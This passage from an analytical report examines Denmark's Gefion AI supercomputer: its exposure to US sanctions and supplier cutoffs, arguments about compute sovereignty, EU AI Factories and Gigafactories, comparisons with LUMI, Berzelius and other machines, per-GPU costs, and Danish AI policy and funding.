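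The US government could more easily stop the hospital's work than read its records. If it sanctioned DCAI, Nvidia and WEKA would have to end their support, and Digital Realty might have to choose between an American order and its Danish contract. If Digital Realty cut off power and cooling, Gefion would stop the same day. Pressure on the landlord may therefore be the quickest way to shut down the machine, though it is a poor way to get the data. Danish authorities could try to keep the building running, since it is in Denmark. Such sanctions would also be an extreme step against an ally.

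The hospital's choices also affect whether an American company holds patient data. DCAI's *Gefion AI Cloud* describes a cheaper and simpler service with shared GPUs, an internet connection and tools from Weights & Biases, an American company whose software records the progress of AI experiments. If researchers sent those records to an account hosted by the company, it would hold any patient information they contained. DCAI says that on Gefion Confidential, such tracking stays inside the customer's environment.

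### Critics of Nvidia-based sovereignty, and the reply

Critics object to calling this arrangement sovereign. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey et al., 2026) argues that companies now sell sovereignty as a product and so get to define it on their own terms. It compares Nvidia with the American and British oil companies in the twentieth-century Middle East. Those companies obtained exclusive rights to land through concessions, and formally sovereign host governments had limited control over their main industry. The paper prints a 2024 Nvidia map of its sovereign AI projects beside a 1942 map from the oil company Esso.

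They acknowledge an obvious weakness in the comparison, which is that oil companies came to take a resource away, whereas Nvidia sells one. DCAI also owns its machine outright, and its customers keep their data. The recommendation to measure how much technology a supplier transfers is more useful for Denmark. A fair test would be how much of the work Danish researchers do with Nvidia's engineers could continue on another company's chips.

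A more direct objection is that a foreign supplier can cut off access, either by choice or because its government requires it. *Securing the Future of Trusted Semiconductor Supply Chains*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that dependence on foreign companies means access "can be conditioned, restricted, or revoked". TRENDS Group's *The Compute Hierarchy* draws on the political scientists Farrell and Newman to distinguish two powers that a company at the centre of a network may have: watching everyone who uses it and cutting them off. An American cloud provider can potentially do both to a Danish hospital. Nvidia has mostly lost the ability to watch Gefion's users, and it can withhold from Denmark only what it has not yet delivered.

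The best argument for buying Gefion is that nobody can easily take back 1,528 GPUs that are already running in Copenhagen, whereas a cloud company can close an account in an afternoon. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) defines sovereignty as operational control, meaning the ability to observe a system, make decisions about it and act on them. DCAI has most of this control. It can give the weather service priority over a drug company, or refuse a customer, without asking Nvidia. Few defenders of national supercomputers believe a small country could make everything itself, and CSET considers full sovereignty infeasible for most nations.

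*Programmable Sovereignty* extends this defence, arguing that a country needs only a small amount of computing under its own control, preferably pooled with others, to make its dependence "reversible". Gefion meets that standard only in part. If Denmark lost access to American clouds, Gefion could run some essential services for a few years while the country looked for other suppliers. But it could not replace those clouds, and its hardware would be ageing. Its value as a fallback also depends on keeping capacity free or being able to displace other customers, which is harder now that the machine is, according to DCAI, nearly full.

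Brookings (2026), a Washington research institute, recommends "managed interdependence", in which a country identifies where it depends on others, finds more than one supplier where it can, and makes it possible to switch between them. DCAI could apply this by testing its most important customers' programs on another company's chips before it next replaces a large part of Gefion. The tests would cost little compared with the machine and would give DCAI a credible alternative when it negotiates with Nvidia.

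## Gefion beside EU AI Factories, other national machines and Danish AI policy

Denmark already had a share in a European supercomputer when Gefion opened, and the EU has since built a public AI computing programme around such machines. Each AI Factory in the programme combines a supercomputer suited to AI with specialists who help companies and researchers use it. The programme is run by the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU), through which the EU and participating countries buy supercomputers together.

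### How an AI Factory works

Countries apply to host an AI Factory, alone or as a group, and EuroHPC JU picks the winners. It announced the first seven in December 2024. They involved 17 countries and €1.5 billion, half of it from the EU, according to *Seven European AI factories selected* by the University of Southern Denmark's eScience Center. By August 2026 there were 19 factories and 13 "Antennas", which connect users in other countries to an existing factory.

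Not every AI Factory has a new computer. That month EuroHPC JU (2026) announced only its sixth contract for a new AI machine. The factory in Finland has served small companies since April 2025 on LUMI, a supercomputer that opened in 2022.

The EU and the host countries typically each pay half the cost and divide the computing time in proportion. The countries allocate their share by their own rules, and EuroHPC JU allocates the EU's share through open calls. Up to 30 per cent of the EU's share can go to industrial innovation, according to ADR Association (2025), a European group for AI, data and robotics. Small and medium-sized companies get this time free, while larger ones can buy it by the hour.

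Waiting times depend on the size of the request. LUMI's *Access calls for AI Factories* offers beginners a small allocation within two working days. Experienced users get an answer in four working days and can receive up to 50,000 GPU-hours, enough to run 256 GPUs for about eight days. Larger requests go through a fuller evaluation, for which EuroHPC JU's *FAQs AI Factories* lists two cut-off dates a month.

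This is hard for Gefion to compete with when the customer is a small Danish company. At the purchase cost worked out earlier, about DKK 10.50 per GPU-hour, 50,000 hours on Gefion come to DKK 525,000, excluding electricity and staff. The same company can apply for that many hours in Finland and pay nothing for them, though it must acknowledge the support, help publicise the programme and write a final report. Those terms suit a project with an end date, but not a hospital that wants a model to answer its staff every day for years, which is closer to the business DCAI now wants.

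### Denmark's share of LUMI and its successor

Denmark is one of the countries behind LUMI, and The Next Platform put Denmark's share at 3 per cent in 2024. LUMI has 11,912 GPUs, so this share equals about 357 of them. SDU eScience Center's *SDU researchers only call for LUMI resources for spring 2026* (2025) describes the share as belonging exclusively to Denmark and therefore as a national resource, although LUMI is in Finland.

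357 GPUs is a small number for a whole country's universities to share. In the first half of 2026, SDU had 69,000 GPU-hours on LUMI to give its own researchers, equivalent to about 16 GPUs running around the clock. Its researchers could also apply for time from the national pool or from the EU's half of LUMI.

LUMI-AI, a much larger successor to LUMI, is due in 2027. Finland leads the project with Czechia, Denmark, Estonia, Norway and Poland. The contract is worth €387.8 million, and EuroHPC JU expects the new machine to have ten times LUMI's AI capacity. Neither EuroHPC JU's announcement nor the Norwegian one gives Denmark's share, but Norway's gives an idea of the price. Norway is paying €20.4 million, or about DKK 150 million, for just over 3 per cent, according to Sigma2's *Norway joins LUMI-AI, Europe's new AI supercomputer* (2026).

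LUMI's GPUs have a combined peak of about 4.6 exaflops at 16 bits. If LUMI-AI has ten times that, Norway's part would be roughly 1.5 exaflops, about the same as the whole of Gefion, for little more than a fifth of the money. But "AI capacity" is a loose term, and if the tenfold increase relies on less precise numbers, Norway's part could be half as large or smaller. LUMI-AI's chips will also be several years newer than Gefion's, so some of the price advantage comes from buying later. Even so, a small country can buy a lot of computing this way if it is willing to wait until 2027 and share control.

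### The planned gigafactories

The EU's next step is the AI Gigafactory, a much larger site that private companies will build and run. Each must have at least three to four times as many advanced AI chips as the most powerful AI Factories. *En dansk gigafabrik til kunstig intelligens?* (Bro and Søgaard, 2026) puts the threshold at 100,000 chips roughly equivalent to Nvidia's H100, or about 65 Gefions. *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (EuroHPC JU, 2026) sets out a plan for up to seven Gigafactories, with winners selected in early 2027 and operations starting within 18 months.

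Lockwood, who writes about supercomputing, contrasts the even funding split behind AI Factories with a gigafactory's 17 per cent from the EU, 17 per cent from member states and 66 per cent from the private consortium. He thinks this looks like a public subsidy for private enterprise. In the final tender, the public side commits to buying computing time instead of paying for construction. This partly addresses his objection because governments get something they can use, but they have to commit years before they know how much they will need.

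Most of the EU's planned funding for AI gigafactories is still uncertain. According to Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026), the EU has committed €1 billion and envisages another €4 billion from its next long-term budget, which it has yet to adopt. If €1 billion covers 17 per cent of the computing equipment, it supports about €5.9 billion of equipment, or €840 million for each of seven sites. The full €5 billion would support about €4.2 billion per site, so building all seven at the Commission's estimate of €4–5 billion each depends on the next budget.

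Bids for the EU's AI gigafactories were originally due on 12 November 2026. In October the EU moved the deadline to 3 December after receiving none, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). The lack of bids meant little, since bidders still had three weeks and seldom submit early. More significantly, EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) later kept the December date for one part of the tender but moved the other to 4 February 2027, because some governments had not yet approved their contributions.

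Denmark was among the countries interested in hosting a gigafactory, according to Bro and Søgaard. But in November, Nokia, Telia and three other companies announced a Nordic-Baltic bid that names sites in Finland, Estonia and Latvia and plans one in Sweden. *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory* (Stan, 2026) mentions no Danish site.

Gigafactories will still depend on American chips, as Stan (2026) points out in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*. Open Future found that the tender also lets "hyperscalers", the largest cloud companies, act as major customers. The services they sell from a gigafactory need not meet the sovereignty conditions. A European site could therefore rent much of its space to the companies it was meant to make Europe less dependent on.

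### Gefion among other machines

The table sets Gefion beside five public or university machines, mostly with figures from around the time each opened.

| Machine | Owner or host | Main funder | AI chips | Cost | Who gets time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gefion, Denmark | DCAI, a company | Novo Nordisk Foundation, EIFO | Nvidia, 1,528 | DKK 700m | Users with a Danish affiliation, who pay or have a grant |
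| LUMI, Finland | EuroHPC JU; CSC is the host | EU and partner countries | AMD, 11,912 | €144.5m, about €200m with running costs | Mostly researchers, free, through EU and national calls |
| Berzelius, Sweden | Linköping University | Knut and Alice Wallenberg Foundation | Nvidia, 752 A100s, plus some newer chips | SEK 300m initial grant | Swedish academics, free, by application |
| Isambard-AI, Britain | University of Bristol | UK government | Nvidia, 5,448 | £225m | Mostly researchers, free, through UK calls |
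| JUPITER, Germany | EuroHPC JU; Jülich is the host | EU and German governments | Nvidia, about 24,000 | €500m with running costs | Mostly researchers, free, through EU and German calls |
| Alps, Switzerland | CSCS, part of ETH Zurich | Swiss government | Nvidia, about 10,800 | About CHF 100m | Researchers by application; some partners pay |

Gefion is the only one of the six that belongs to a company, and the only one that academics normally need money to use. Only Berzelius, which is three years older, has fewer chips.

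Berzelius is the closest comparison to Gefion because it is also an Nvidia SuperPOD paid for by a private foundation. Bache put the total investment in its GPUs at about DKK 250 million. The Wallenberg foundation, however, gave Berzelius to a university that already ran supercomputers for Swedish researchers. The university needs no sales staff and does not have to earn back the purchase price, so a month of low demand wastes capacity but does not threaten anyone's business. But Berzelius depends on a new gift whenever its chips wear out, and it does little for companies.

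Sweden has since found public money for its next machine. In April 2026, EuroHPC JU signed a contract for an AI Factory supercomputer at the same university, with large-scale storage for sensitive data (EuroHPC JU, 2026). The Danish foundation chose a company that could charge for its services and attract investors, which allowed DCAI to raise money from Netcompany. But most Danish researchers cannot use the national machine without a budget.

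LUMI shows that a European buyer can avoid Nvidia at large scale, though it still buys American chips. LUMI's GPUs come from AMD, Nvidia's main American rival. Code written for CUDA takes work to adapt to them, but the Finnish company Silo AI developed its large language models on the machine, according to LUMI. AMD bought Silo AI in 2024, so a publicly funded European machine helped to build a company that is now American-owned. LUMI-AI will also use AMD chips. Its builder is Bull, the French supercomputer business that was part of Eviden when Eviden installed Gefion.

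### Cost per GPU

Gefion's initial cost of DKK 700 million for 1,528 GPUs works out at about DKK 458,000 (€61,000) per GPU. LUMI's purchase price was about €12,000 per GPU, so Gefion appears five times as expensive.

Much of that gap comes from differences in what the figures include. The Novo Nordisk Foundation's contribution was for "initial costs", so some of it may have paid for setting up a company. The Next Platform guessed that the total included system software and support but not operating costs, whereas JUPITER's €500 million includes years of operation. The number of GPUs is also debatable, because each of LUMI's GPUs contains two processors that programs treat as separate GPUs. Counting them separately would halve LUMI's cost per GPU.

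At 16 bits, one of Gefion's H100s is also about 2.6 times as fast as one of LUMI's GPUs. Per unit of peak 16-bit performance, Gefion therefore cost about twice as much as LUMI, not five times as much. Some of the remaining difference probably reflects LUMI's size, because a buyer of 12,000 chips can bargain harder than a buyer of 1,500, and some reflects the price of a ready-made Nvidia system that DCAI could put to use within months.

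Power gives a better sense of scale than money. Each of Gefion's 191 servers can draw up to 10.2 kilowatts, or just under two megawatts in total, not counting cooling, storage and the network. The largest commercial AI data centre now has close to a gigawatt of power, nearly 500 times as much.

### Where Gefion fits in Danish policy

Denmark's first national AI strategy, from 2019, set aside about DKK 60 million for the years to 2027. It covered ethics, public data, Danish language resources and public-sector trials, but did not provide for a national AI computer.

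The Danish government's next AI plan came in December 2024, more than a month after the king switched Gefion on. In it, the government argued that society should worry more about doing too little with AI than about doing slightly too much. Elektronikfokus' *Strategisk politisk indsats skal bane vej for AI i Danmark* describes four initiatives, with DKK 62.5 million for 2024 to 2027. That modest sum would have paid for 136 GPUs at Gefion's cost per GPU.

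The Danish digital ministry asked parliament's finance committee to release the first DKK 11 million (Digitaliseringsministeriet, 2024). Of this, DKK 4.5 million was for research, DKK 1.5 million for the government's digital agency and DKK 5 million for CAISA, a new centre for AI in society that later published Bro and Søgaard's paper on gigafactories. The state was therefore paying for advice on large-scale computing but left the country's main AI computer to a foundation. A broader digitalisation agreement provides DKK 740 million over the same four years, according to the Danish Agency for Digital Government's *Danish strategies for artificial intelligence*, but it is for digital development in general.

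The 2026 government platform, Statsministeriet's *Det politiske grundlag for firkløverregeringen*, has a chapter on a "strategic and balanced" approach to AI. The government wants Denmark to lead in the development and responsible use of the technology. The platform records what the governing parties have agreed to pursue, but the money has to come from later budgets.

Gefion came before the public plans that now seem to include it. The foundation announced its purchase nine months before the December 2024 plan. The state took part through EIFO, whose first DKK 100 million was more than the entire budget of the four-year AI plan. That money bought shares in a company and gave the ministry responsible for AI no say.

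In September 2025, Denmark's national contact point added Gefion to the OECD's database of government AI policies. The entry, *National center for AI innovation* (2025), names the Novo Nordisk Foundation as the responsible organisation. That is accurate, but it is unusual for a country to list a private foundation's initiative as national policy.

### A national machine, a shared one or rented chips

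Gefion filled the gap that DCAI described. In a guide for Copenhagen Business School's library, Nondal wrote that none of Denmark's big university supercomputers had a GPU cluster close to Gefion's size. The Danish part of LUMI had less than a quarter as many GPUs as Gefion, and its GPUs were slower.

Public access was also slow. Danish academics apply for national computing time twice a year through the Danish e-Infrastructure Consortium (DeiC), which coordinates it for the universities. Roskilde University's notice *Apply for HPC resources H2-2026* (2026) gave a deadline of 10 March 2026 for time starting on 1 July. Even a researcher who applied on the last day waited 16 weeks, and anyone who missed the deadline had to wait for the next round or find time elsewhere. Smaller projects can often get time locally without this delay.

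In 2025 the public system partly broke down. DeiC's chair resigned in May, after which its board could not make financial decisions, according to SDU eScience Center's *Fewer resources in national HPC call* (2025). Negotiations over the Danish machines stalled, and the autumn call offered researchers only LUMI, which is in Finland. This episode supports having a source of computing outside DeiC, but it also counts against the idea that a domestic machine is always safer.

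Shared European capacity is hard to beat on price for research. Users pay nothing, and Norway's contribution to LUMI-AI suggests that governments get good value as well. LUMI's operators cite a study finding that each euro spent on CSC's computing services returns €25–37 to the economy, but that figure doesn't show whether a shared machine is a better investment than spending the same money on a national one or on rented time.

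Denmark also has a newer public alternative, Bitten, a supercomputer with 128 Nvidia B200 GPUs that SDU opened in May 2026. Researchers and students use it through UCloud, a national platform with more than 23,000 users. In ordinary 16-bit arithmetic, a B200 is about 2.3 times as fast as one of Gefion's H100s, so Bitten has only about a fifth of Gefion's capacity. *Denmark increases generative AI capabilities with new leading supercomputer at SDU* (Johansson, 2026) nevertheless calls Bitten the country's most capable system for generative AI, with each GPU up to 15 times as powerful as one of Gefion's. The claim is presumably based on that factor, which would make Bitten equivalent to 1,920 Gefion GPUs, but a factor of 15 is a best case of the kind Nvidia quotes for inference.

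SDU and DeiC are spending more than DKK 100 million on Bitten over five years, or at least DKK 18 per GPU-hour if it is never idle. Allowing for Bitten's faster chips, that is less than Gefion's purchase cost alone per GPU-hour, although a foundation donated Bitten's data centre. Johansson also reports that Bitten is up to five times cheaper than commercial clouds, but doesn't name the clouds or chips compared. Even if the figure is right, it assumes that Bitten is busy. Cloud customers don't pay for idle hours, so a computer that costs a fifth as much per available hour is no cheaper if people use it only a fifth of the time.

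Renting therefore makes most sense when demand is irregular or hard to predict. SDU rents some capacity too. Its *GPUs as a service* (2026) announced a framework agreement for renting GPUs to support UCloud. A university can own enough chips for its normal load and rent more for the peaks.

Demand is the weakest part of the case for buying a large training machine. Bro and Søgaard conclude that demand is currently higher for inference than for training, and that small companies and public institutions usually get more from chips designed for inference. They also estimate that chips make up two-thirds of a data centre's cost and typically need replacing every two or three years. On that schedule, Gefion's early idle hours used up a large part of its GPUs' useful life.

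Bitten's designers tried to avoid this problem by filling only about 30 per cent of the data centre at first, leaving room to add newer GPUs as demand grows. DCAI could have done the same in 2024, starting with perhaps 500 H100s and adding Blackwell chips later. The largest training jobs would have had to wait or run in Finland, and Nvidia might have been less interested in a smaller showcase. But DCAI would have had fewer idle chips in its first year and more money left for the inference hardware it is buying now.
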